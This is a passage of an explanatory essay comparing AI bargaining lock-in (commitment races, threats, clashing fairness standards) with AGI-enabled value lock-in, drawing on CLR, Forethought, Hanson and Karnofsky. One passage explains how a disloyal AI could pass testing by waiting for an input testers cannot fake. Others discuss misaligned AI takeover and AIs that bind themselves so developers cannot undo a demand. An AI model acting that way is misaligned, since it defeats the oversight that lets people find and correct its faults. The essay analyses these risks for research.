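# Bargaining lock-in and value lock-in: do early AI conflict dispositions and early AI values become permanent in the same way?

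## What do the two lock-in claims say?

In research on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, lock-in means an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. The bargaining claim comes mainly from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Researchers there fear that the way AI systems bargain, make threats and commit themselves may become fixed early, and that a tendency towards costly conflict could then be too late to correct. The value claim, which is broader, is that advanced AI could fix the values of those who hold power, or the institutions they rule through, for millions of years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued for it at length, and the philosopher William MacAskill and others at the research organisation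 Forethought have developed it further. No published work seems to compare the two claims directly. The closest is Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which weighs the gains from early binding deals against the chance to reflect first.

### AGI, successors and intent alignment

The value claim depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this to mean AI good enough that, for any particular human, somebody could build a system that does every task at least as well and at least as cheaply. Their argument does not require superintelligence. Lock-in could become feasible some time after AGI arrives, because AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop.

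The bargaining claim can rest on weaker assumptions about AI. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton used the looser concept of transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He included humans with narrow but powerful AI tools among the parties who might fail to cooperate.

Both literatures emphasize successors, the AI systems that an earlier system or its developer builds to replace it. The builder may be able to choose a successor's goals and instructions in a way that no government can choose the character of the next government. The bargaining claim also usually assumes a multipolar world, with several powerful AI systems or AI-assisted groups, none of them dominant. Clifton thought a single dominant actor would at first sight make conflict less likely, at least once its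 dominance was secure, but he doubted that the full analysis would be so simple.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its overseers want. Such a system may still misread its overseers, lack the skill to reach a deal, or bind itself when it cannot consult anyone, so two intent-aligned systems could fight a war that neither set of overseers would have approved on reflection. Under the value claim, alignment can help lock in values, because a group that can reliably align AI with its own goals can also use AI to entrench them. Leaving alignment unsolved would not keep the future open either. If people keep building more capable systems without solving it, Finnveden and his co-authors expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

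### A bargaining policy, through one dispute

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt, including lawsuits and diplomacy, to settle a dispute over resources. In his model, two AI agents each report what they demand and what they will do if talks fail, such as walk away or start a conflict. Before the talks, each agent can also bind itself, for example by committing never to accept less than half or by handing its remaining decisions to a successor. An agent's bargaining policy is how it makes demands, answers offers and threats, commits itself, and acts if talks fail.

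Clifton's 2020 agenda illustrates what goes into such a policy with a territorial dispute taken from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries, North and South, claim a territory worth *d* to each. North would win a war with probability *p*, and war reduces each side's payoff by *c*. If one fights and the other surrenders, the fighter gets *d* and the other gets nothing. If both fight, North can expect *pd* − *c* and South (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If both trust a war simulator in which North wins a share *p* of the runs, they could instead let a single run decide who gets the territory. Their expected payoffs would then be *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each could expect *c* more than from war.

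If, for illustration, *d* = 100, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 20, war is worth 40 to North and 20 to South, while the simulated war is worth 60 to North and 40 to South. If the countries can also divide the land, any split that gives North between 40 and 80 is better for both than fighting, so a war needs an explanation. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* traces conflict between rational agents to private information, inability to commit, miscoordination, and preferences that make conflict less bad for the agents themselves. Combining this list with DiGiovanni's model gives a bargaining policy five parts, although neither author divides it in quite this way.

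The first category is preferences about conflict. If North is spiteful and feels every unit South gets as a loss of half a unit, it will reject any split that gives it less than about 53, where before it would have accepted 40. If North cares only about South's losses, its threshold rises to 80, which is the most South would concede before preferring to fight, so no deal remains that both would prefer to war. Clifton thinks such pure spite is unlikely, but he worries that milder spite, or a taste for risk, shrinks the range of acceptable deals and so worsens every other cause of conflict.

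Even without spite, North and South have to pick a point between 40 and 80, so they need a standard for a fair split. North may think 60 is fair because it would win six wars in ten, while South may think each side should get 50. Their demands add up to 110, and neither has made an error that more intelligence would obviously correct. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises this problem in its 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies. It warns that even advanced AIs might fail to agree on how to split what they are negotiating over.

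Beliefs about the other side can also cause a war by themselves. If North thinks that South will surrender with probability *q*, attacking is worth 40 + 60*q* to North, which is more than a guaranteed 60 when *q* is above one third. North may be wrong about South's resolve, and then the mistake hurts both sides. South could prevent the mistake by proving how hard it would fight, unless the proof would give away a secret weapon. Each side also has to guess what the other has committed to. DiGiovanni does not assume that agents guess well, so the agents in his model may not reach an equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's.

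By the time talks begin, either side may have made commitments that it can't take back. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may bind their successors before either finds out. In the territorial dispute, the two demands would add up to 120 per cent of the land and lead to a war that both sides would have given up land to avoid. A contest in which each side gains by binding itself first is called a commitment race.

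The remaining part is the technical ability to commit and to disclose information. The simulated war settles the dispute only if the loser honours the result, which a loser has no reason to do without a commitment in place. AI systems might be better than states at committing and disclosing information. Clifton suggests that they could let their counterparts inspect copies of them, or build a successor whose goal is to act according to the treaty. He is wary of calling this an improvement, though, because more credible commitments also mean more credible threats, and a partial gain in credibility could raise the total losses from conflict.

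### Lock-in and path dependence

In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out, and a much smaller set of possibilities has any non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are roughly those of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather as random. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition. So would a scattering of independent groups into space, if it made global coordination permanently infeasible.

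They are most concerned about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The lock-in need not be permanent. It would still count if it lasted a billion years and ended when a stronger alien civilisation arrived, or if it lasted a few million years, provided that the values substantially affected how good the future was.

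Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This definition leaves open who must find change almost impossible. If the rulers are AI systems built to dislike a certain change, it is unclear whether they have the option of making it. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid the question by asking only what is likely to happen. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to argument.

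Path dependence is the lasting influence of early choices on later ones, which may still leave room for change. Economists have used "lock-in" for this milder kind of influence. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes how switching costs and network effects (the gain from using what others use) can tie customers, or whole markets, to early choices. Customers can still leave if they bear the switching costs. MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between path dependence and lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he reads the definition of lock-in by Finnveden and his co-authors as a large amount of predictable path dependence, because no threshold determines how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". In his example, either the United States or China becomes the dominant power once superintelligence exists. The regime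 might change dramatically in later centuries, but which country became dominant could still alter what one should expect of the far future.

CLR's researchers use "lock-in" differently. DiGiovanni describes agents that lock in incompatible demands, meaning that they have bound themselves, and his model does not specify how long the effects last. For this comparison, bargaining lock-in is best understood as a bargaining policy, or whatever produces it, becoming fixed before anyone can correct its faults. Such a policy can be short-lived, since it only has to last until the dispute that it mishandles. The resulting war would also be a lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it if it permanently wiped out one side's values, but probably not if everybody recovered. The CLR texts do not draw this distinction, but it follows from comparing the definitions.

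### The two arguments in premises

The parts of the bargaining claim are scattered over several CLR texts. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

- B1. Several powerful AI systems or AI-assisted groups will have disputes over resources, and none of them will dominate the others.
- B2. High capability will not always keep them out of conflicts that leave every side worse off.
- B3. Their bargaining policies help to determine whether such conflicts happen, and early training, design and commitments shape those policies.
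- B4. Some of those early influences will become irreversible before anyone finds and corrects the faults in them.
- B5. Intent alignment will not reliably prevent this.
- B6. Therefore an early fault in how AI systems bargain could lead to catastrophic conflict that nobody is able to head off.

B2 has the firmest support because it draws on a long literature about why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. B4 is the claim about lock-in, and its proponents are cautious about it. Clifton writes of the need to avoid "locking in catastrophic commitments early on" but does not say there how probable this is. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default. It argues for acting now because the stakes are very large and this outcome is not overwhelmingly likely, since AIs or the humans working with them might rule the option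 out by mistake.

The value claim is easier to set out, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman state its first three premises themselves:

- V1. AGI will make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing information.
- V2. With enough investment, people could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully until something external stopped them, or until the values themselves called for an end.
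- V3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years.
- V4. Some group with enough power may well choose to build such institutions, or arrive at them step by step.
- V5. Which values those institutions would serve is still open, and depends on events that could happen fairly soon.
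- V6. Therefore events in the coming decades could fix the values of the powerful for millions of years.

V1 to V3 claim only that something is feasible, not that it is likely. The Forethought paper describes the arguments for preserving information and fending off disruption as solid. It treats V2 as less certain, because an AI system's values might drift in ways that the paper cannot identify and rule out. It still concludes that, alien civilisations aside, it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

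They leave V4 and V5 much more open. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution whose goal they could not later change. Perhaps most people, given long enough to think, would come to similar views about what is good, and then it would matter less who held power first. MacAskill goes further. In his Forethought essay, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement with no model behind it, but unlike V1 to V3, it is a claim about likelihood.

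B1 also requires rivals, whereas V3 requires most of the world's powers to act as one. MacAskill's view narrows this gap, because he thinks lock-in could happen before any single power becomes dominant. Two countries could design their military and law-enforcement AI to uphold a treaty between them indefinitely, if each could verify that the other had done so. The countries would bargain over the treaty's terms, and any faults in that bargaining would last as long as the treaty.

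## How could advanced AI fix values or institutions permanently?

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last forever, but none has succeeded. In their Forethought paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four main obstacles. Foreign powers invade, as when the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Rulers age and die, and their successors want different things. New technology favours new values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Coups and revolutions bring regimes down, often because the army or the police stop obeying. They argue that AGI could remove or greatly weaken all four obstacles, in which case the instability of past states is weak evidence about future ones.

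It is unclear how much each obstacle has mattered. For example, Finnveden and his co-authors cite Bryan Caplan's view that death and succession were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would do little to preserve a regime, and the argument depends mostly on its other steps.

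### Storing values without loss

An institution can't follow its founders' values for long if nobody knows what the founders would have said about new problems. Written records help, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. A digital mind could answer such questions. If whole-brain emulation (simulating a particular person's brain on a computer) becomes possible, the founders could leave copies of themselves. Otherwise, they could discuss difficult cases at length with an AGI until it understood what they meant by, say, "preserving democracy", then store that AGI to judge new cases.

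Engineers already know how to protect data, including a stored mind. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them share for each bit. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent 1 in 100 chance of flipping between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five copies about once in 100,000. If the institution corrects any copies that disagree with the majority at every check, errors do not build up. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage.

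Computation needs protection too, because an error in one step can corrupt the next. An institution could run each step on several machines and pass on the most common output. For a computation with *w* operations, the redundancy needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. Going from 10¹² operations to 10²⁴ would double the redundancy.

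These calculations assume that errors occur independently, but a meteor that hit a data centre would damage every bit stored there at once. The institution would therefore spread copies across the Earth, and eventually across other planets, and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. The AI staff are also software, so the same precautions would keep old age or assassination from ending their service. Once AGI exists, storage relies less on speculative technology than any other step in the argument.

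### Handing the institution's work to AI

Someone also has to act on the stored values. States now depend on officials and soldiers who have wishes of their own, and a coup can succeed because those people join it or stand aside. If aligned AGI did their jobs, that kind of coup would become impossible. Finnveden and his co-authors require such a system to pursue the institution's goal about as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would, and to fail only by accident, never by acting against the institution. Ordinary mistakes are tolerable because the backups can absorb them.

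They accept that nobody knows how to build AI this reliable yet. But they think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem, because nobody would have to control a superintelligence. An institution without rivals could also use very slow and expensive checks, because it could forbid faster systems that it trusted less. And the AI's values could match the founders' only roughly, since founders who distrust their descendants might prefer an AI that mostly shares their views to a long line of human heirs, each of whom passes the values on imperfectly.

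Brain emulations would transfer a founder's goals in great detail, but human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person may come into conflict because each wants happiness for itself. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill gives the example of Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. It might, but only if the copies cared more about the regime than about which of them led it.

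### Controlling value drift

Digital error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but it does not prevent a correctly running program from changing its own goals. An AGI that governs a country has to keep learning, which could change its goals. Protecting them would be enough if they were stored in a separate file that learning never altered, but human values appear to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience alters. Goals also refer to concepts, such as "person" or "vote", and may change if the system's understanding of those concepts changes.

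Finnveden and his co-authors therefore look for ways to keep an institution stable even if its individual AI systems sometimes drift. For example, a hypothetical institution created to preserve democracy might have to decide, ten thousand years later, whether two digital minds that have merged should have one vote or two. The AI systems that run its elections have learned a great deal since the founding and may have drifted, so the institution starts up fresh copies of the original judge. These copies know nothing about the modern world, so they need a briefing. To stop the briefing from deciding the answer, the institution gives the copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and lets them discuss the question before they vote. If the verdict still depends on the order in which a copy heard the arguments, the process is faulty.

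Less-informed copies of an AI system can also check better-informed ones. If an original copy is given an accurate summary of an experienced copy's reasoning and is confident that the experienced copy has violated a rule it was never supposed to break, the institution has found a case of drift. For routine work, the institution could reset its systems often to a thoroughly tested state. Research takes longer, so an AI researcher could have supervisors who spend less time with the material and have to approve every new design.

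Majority votes only remove drift that is effectively random. If an argument changes every copy's mind in the same direction, the vote will be unanimous and won't correct the change. An institution that feared this enough could build weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep everybody else away from it. It could also stop philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress so that its judges never meet an unfamiliar case. Given these options, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. The estimate seems reasonable for an institution willing to stagnate, but it is harder to assess for one that wants to keep learning. An institution that stagnated too early might never develop the means to leave the Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

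Testing might miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The system could easily check the factors by multiplying them. Testers would then have to read its intentions from its internal computations, or supervise it closely whenever it received an unprecedented input. Finnveden and his co-authors think that an institution willing to pay for transparency could probably get a high degree of it, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty. They also warn that constant resets and tests might seriously wrong the AI systems, if those systems have interests that matter morally.

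### Disasters, rivals and the dominant institution

The remaining threats come from outside the institution. In analyzing them, Finnveden and his co-authors assume a dominant institution that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of stably aligned AI agents, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible.

Natural disasters would pose little threat to an AI-run institution. The paper cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural events carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because their dust can block the sun for years and kill the plants that people and animals eat. An AI civilisation could live on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals in one or two billion years, so the institution would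 have to settle other solar systems to last longer.

A hostile population could not shut the institution down by going on strike, since AI systems would do all the essential work. The institution could in principle prevent attacks by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $90,000 a year. No government could afford that for everybody. The argument therefore relies on AGI making society far richer and on computing getting much cheaper, as it has in the past, by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade.

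Less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution mainly has to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed regions of space. It could prevent revolutions and still let the population vote. The paper's main doubt is about cyberattacks, which might cause worldwide damage in a centralised world that a decentralised one would have avoided. In an online debate, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one participant compares a lasting regime to multicellular organisms, which have kept their cells from "rebelling" for hundreds of millions of years. But a world government would be more like a single body, and individual bodies do get cancer and die. Multicellular life continues because they leave offspring.

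Dominance would also weaken the effect of new technology on values and institutions. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy because it favoured large settled groups, which needed hierarchical organisation. But such advantages change who rules only when the contestants are fairly evenly matched, and a dominant institution would be so far ahead that no plausible invention could let a weak faction overtake it. Eventually there might be no major inventions left to make, a state this literature calls technological maturity. Foreign intervention would also end, unless it came from aliens, and the paper does not expect anyone to meet them for billions of years.

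In this argument, dominance lets the institution control drift as well as defend itself, because an institution with strong rivals could not spend freely on supervision, use outdated AI or halt research. The paper only briefly considers whether such a dominant institution would arise.

### What MacAskill adds

MacAskill's 2025 Forethought essay argues against the view that the effects of our actions fade over time unless those actions prevent extinction. He accepts the argument about AGI-based institutions and describes how one could enforce a constitution. The rulers would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, make all military and police AI obey it, and occasionally reload the original AGI to check its successors. He mostly adds ways that lasting influence could begin without a world government. One country could set up such a constitution at home, and it would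 last if that country later became dominant or kept a stable share of world power. Treaties enforced in the same way could make national commitments irrevocable.

He also thinks that later rulers may not need to suppress dissent. Most future minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, so a dictator could fill a country with citizens who sincerely support the regime. The same technology could fix values in a free society. If moral progress depends on each generation growing up with somewhat different views, it may stop once parents and developers can decide what the next generation will believe. People might also fix their own beliefs, for example by making their religious faith immune to evidence.

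Another route is defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Rival powers could then coexist for millions of years. Trade might change their shares of the universe, but MacAskill expects the initial allocation to influence the final one very strongly.

MacAskill also thinks concentrated power is fairly likely. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates AI progress, to turn a small lead into a decisive one. At the least, one country or alliance would become far stronger than all the others. If the result were a dictatorship, the dictator could later give up power or reflect on their values, but nothing would force them to listen to opposing arguments. He adds that people who seize power on this scale are more likely than average to be sadistic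 or psychopathic.

The rulers could secure their position permanently in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to stay in power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Lasting this way for very long requires a high chance of success at every stage. If each stage is twice as long as the last, reaching a million years takes seventeen stages. A government with a 90 per cent chance of success at each stage has about a 17 per cent chance of completing them all, and one with a 99 per cent chance at each has about an 84 per cent chance. MacAskill doesn't estimate the chance of success at each stage, so it remains unclear whether early success would usually or only rarely lead to escape velocity.

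He does give probabilities for other things. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over 1 in 3. In the essay, he cites 2025 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. The fall of about a third that he expects in the variance of the future's value does not imply a one in three chance of permanent lock-in, because many partial influences could add up to the same reduction without any one of them settling the future.

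### Would learning and age wear the values down?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations need not die of old age, but their values still change a great deal. Software can be copied forever, but people keep changing it and it decays. Hanson also thinks there are good reasons to doubt that AGI will keep its values in a separate module, as some researchers expect.

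Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* asks whether a world government would decay as large computer programs do, and leaves the question open. Programmers adapt a large program to new needs with one patch after another. The patches make its parts depend on each other, so each further change is harder, and eventually the owners discard the program and write a new one. Hanson sees a similar pattern in legal systems, which become more complex and harder to change unless somebody simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. He also points to the rise and fall of empires.

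Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a partial answer: a founding AGI kept in storage doesn't accumulate patches, so it can judge what has gone wrong whenever the working institution becomes tangled. But the original knows nothing about the present, so it depends on briefings, specialists and supervisors, which could become tangled themselves. Still, Hanson's argument gives more reason to expect an institution to lose its competence than to expect its values to change. The systems in his examples become more rigid as they age, and they disappear because something newer replaces them. A decaying world government without rivals might govern worse and worse while its official values stayed the same. Hanson lists entrenchment among the dangers of global governance, so he could accept this conclusion.

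### Would competition keep values changing?

Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he lists it among the argument's weakest points and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He still thinks technology could remove most causes of social change, including ageing, generational turnover, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. The exception is competition between societies, because governments of digital people could still attack each other or negotiate under the threat of attack.

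Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. A head start of a few months in automating science could give the leader the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Settlements in space might also be easier to defend than to attack. Hanson doubts that any single project will gain such a large lead over the rest of the world. He adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would probably meet alien rivals in about a billion years. That leaves room for a lock-in of many millions of years, though perhaps not a permanent one.

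Little more than informal guesses exist about whether defenders would have the advantage over attackers in space. In an online discussion of a talk by Joe Carlsmith about whether good values can survive competition, one commenter put the chance of such defence-dominance at about 80 per cent. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised the opposite possibility, that immortal powers with conflicting values might fight until natural selection determined which survived. MacAskill's essay describes what would follow from defence-dominance but does not show that defence-dominance is likely.

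Finnveden and his co-authors also reply that if alignment is solved, AI systems with very different final goals might be equally good at building factories, weapons and spacecraft, in which case competition would not favour any particular values. This argument is strongest for powers willing to postpone everything else until they are secure. A power that spent its resources on its citizens' comfort now could still lose ground to one that spent them on expansion.

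Competition might also make the future predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy full of the most productive and aggressive beings, who do little except strive for resources. Hanson thinks decentralised competition could eventually settle on the values best suited to spreading. If the same values would win whatever happened earlier, this is not lock-in under the Forethought paper's definition, because no early choice would determine those values. Early choices could still determine whether such competition happens at all, which is part of why Karnofsky thinks the coming century could matter so much.

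### Would reflection bring values together?

Moral views might converge after long reflection if there are moral facts that careful inquiry tends to discover, or if very different agents all find reasons to cooperate with similar reasoners elsewhere in the universe. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that their claim that institutions could lock in a wide variety of values would then be false for any institution that took philosophy seriously. It would be true only of institutions that refused to ask certain questions.

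MacAskill worries that some powerful people might avoid learning moral truths that conflict with what they already want. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reply in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that people who avoid other views also make it harder to spread their own. A hermit can protect his beliefs by retreating to the desert, but he may die there without passing them on, while a preacher who wants converts risks being persuaded by the people he talks to. They argue that values should improve over time if open exchange favours truth over catchiness. Their reply works in a world of many competing groups, but a dominant institution would have no competitors to punish its isolation. Both competition and convergence on moral truth are therefore much weaker safeguards once such an institution exists.

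Goldstein and Salib also doubt that fixed values would do as much harm as people fear. They argue that markets give people what they want even when buyers and sellers are selfish, so a society could become better off without any moral progress. They accept that this argument is weaker if a good life consists of particular things, such as pleasure or friendship, that people might not want.

Hanson doubts that deliberation has changed values much in the past. He is more worried about the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would avoid irreversible steps while it works out what is good. Any authority strong enough to hold back competition for centuries might use that strength to lock in its own values. MacAskill recognises part of this difficulty. He says society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the lock-in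 paradox.

### Would anybody build such an institution?

In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued against aiming for one vision of utopia, because locking in today's best guesses would also lock in errors nobody can see yet. Perhaps most people would agree, but they may not be the ones who decide.

Goldstein and Salib press this objection furthest. They point out that no dominant institution has ever existed, and they treat lock-in as mainly a question of how institutions behave rather than what technology allows. Liberal democracies have elections, separate powers and individual rights to prevent any group from becoming permanently dominant. If AGI arises in such societies, it is unclear why their many factions would agree to give up these protections. Groups that want a binding compromise can already use contracts and legislation of varying strength, and may see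 no need for a deal that AI enforces for a million years. A ruling group's AI systems might also have their own goals, and might bargain with the group or turn against it.

The last point matters only if alignment fails, in which case humans may not decide what gets locked in. The historical point is weaker than it looks, because a world government has been technologically feasible only for a short time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several motives for seeking stability. Many groups would want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation, since a single use could be enough to do so. If AGI speeds up wars and inventions so much that decades of upheaval fit into a year, leaders may want a far more stable world just to survive for a normal lifetime. Great wealth would also make it easier to devote resources to stability, for anyone who does not need them all for something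 else. People could have any of these motives without wanting to fix a whole set of values, but each could lead them to build systems that later rulers might use to do that.

The Forethought paper and Karnofsky also argue that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society can still choose lock-in later, while a locked-in society will not choose to reopen. If an open society has a 1 per cent chance of locking itself in each century, the chance that it does so within 10,000 years is about 63 per cent. If the chance starts at 1 per cent but halves every century, the total never rises above 2 per cent. Strong liberal institutions might produce the second pattern, as Goldstein and Salib would hope. But Finnveden and his co-authors would regard a society where lock-in had become permanently unlikely as already stable in one important respect. Karnofsky's most open future is stable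 in the same respect, since people may have to set up and maintain specific measures to prevent both lock-in and unrestrained competition.

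## How could a tendency towards conflict harden early?

A dominant institution without rivals can test its AI systems for as long as it likes. The bargaining claim concerns AI systems that have rivals, and these may lose ground if they wait for more testing. Researchers have described several ways a fault in how these systems bargain could harden early, and some of these faults would be much harder to undo than others.

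### Racing to commit

The best-known account is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat itself, because once the threat has been made, giving in has better consequences than resisting. When two of these agents play Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, whoever first throws their steering wheel out of the window wins.

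Which agent commits first depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, and not necessarily on which acts earlier in time. An agent that works out its rival's commitment, even just by thinking, will adapt to it, so each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought very much. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns to pass or to take most of a growing pot. Both would gain if they kept passing, but each does better by taking just before the other does.

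Commitments can lead to conflict even when they aren't greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

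The two standards can clash. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and B uses Nash, their demands add up to about 117, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

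Kokotajlo describes his claims as "weakly held" and does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome. He also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, which people can't do. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and the threat would have been much more serious if she could have made any commitment she liked. He adds that some AI systems might be hard to retaliate against, or might not care about their reputation because they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit weakness.

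An agent in a commitment race deliberately makes its demand hard to withdraw, because a rival has little reason to yield to a demand that the agent could take back. This makes later correction especially unlikely, since developers who discovered a mistaken demand would face a system that they, or the system itself, had built to resist changing it.

### A worked example

The following game is an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Two AIs have 100 units to split, and each must decide whether to stay flexible or commit to demanding 60. Two flexible AIs take 50 each. A committed AI gets 60 from a flexible one, which keeps 40. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. Each AI's own payoff is:

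| | The other stays flexible | The other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 40 |
| Commit to 60 | 60 | 0 |

If the other AI commits with probability *p*, committing is worth 60(1 − *p*) on average, and staying flexible is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. Committing is better when *p* is below 20 per cent. Suppose each AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will commit. Each then expects 54 from committing and 49 from staying flexible, so both commit and both get nothing, because each underestimated the chance that the other would commit.

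Accurate beliefs would reduce the danger but not remove it. If each AI committed 20 per cent of the time, neither could gain by changing its behaviour, and 4 per cent of disputes would still end in a fight. Larger demands increase the danger. For a demand of *x* between 50 and 100, an AI does better by committing whenever *p* is below (*x* − 50)/50, so one that plans to demand 90 would commit even if it thought the other was 75 per cent likely to do the same. This assumes that flexible AIs accept whatever a committed one leaves them. If they sometimes refused, large demands would be less attractive.

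The fight also depends on timing, because the second AI would accept 40 if it could see the first one's commitment before making its own. If verification is delayed, both may commit before either can check what the other has done, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of two AIs that bind their successors. To avoid this, each AI could demand 60 unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI might worry that a rival who saw this exception would exploit it by demanding more, and so prefer a commitment without exceptions.

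Faster verification might not be enough either, since an AI can have reasons not to look at its rival's program. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, two AIs, Alice and Bob, can register their bargaining programs on a server. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice could monitor the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob looks, because looking suggests he is prepared to adapt. Bob may then prefer to choose without looking and risk a fight. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, an agent can likewise close its own information channels to show a rival that an early commitment won't influence it.

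### Systems that cannot commit or disclose

An AI could also end up in a conflict because its designers never gave it the means to avoid one. In the territorial dispute between North and South, the land is worth 100 to each side and war costs each side 20. Suppose North knows it would win nine wars in ten, but South believes North would win only four in ten. North expects 70 from war and South expects 40, so no division of the land satisfies both. If North could prove its strength, South would see that war was worth −10 to it, and both sides would prefer any split that gave North at least 70. They would still need a way to make the agreement binding.

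Some of the necessary abilities are technical. DiGiovanni mentions interpretability tools, which could make commitments verifiable by letting outsiders check an AI's internal workings, and software that separates an AI's basic demands from a procedure for renegotiating them. Developers who build a system that nobody can inspect may therefore unintentionally restrict how it can bargain years later.

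This fault looks easier to repair than a binding commitment. Developers could add better tools or build a more transparent successor, if they do so before a dispute arises. It may be harder to give an AI the ability to prove what it would have demanded if its rival had behaved differently, which some cooperative schemes require, as DiGiovanni notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Such a claim may be harder to verify than a promise about what the AI will do next.

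### Fairness standards and beliefs from separate training

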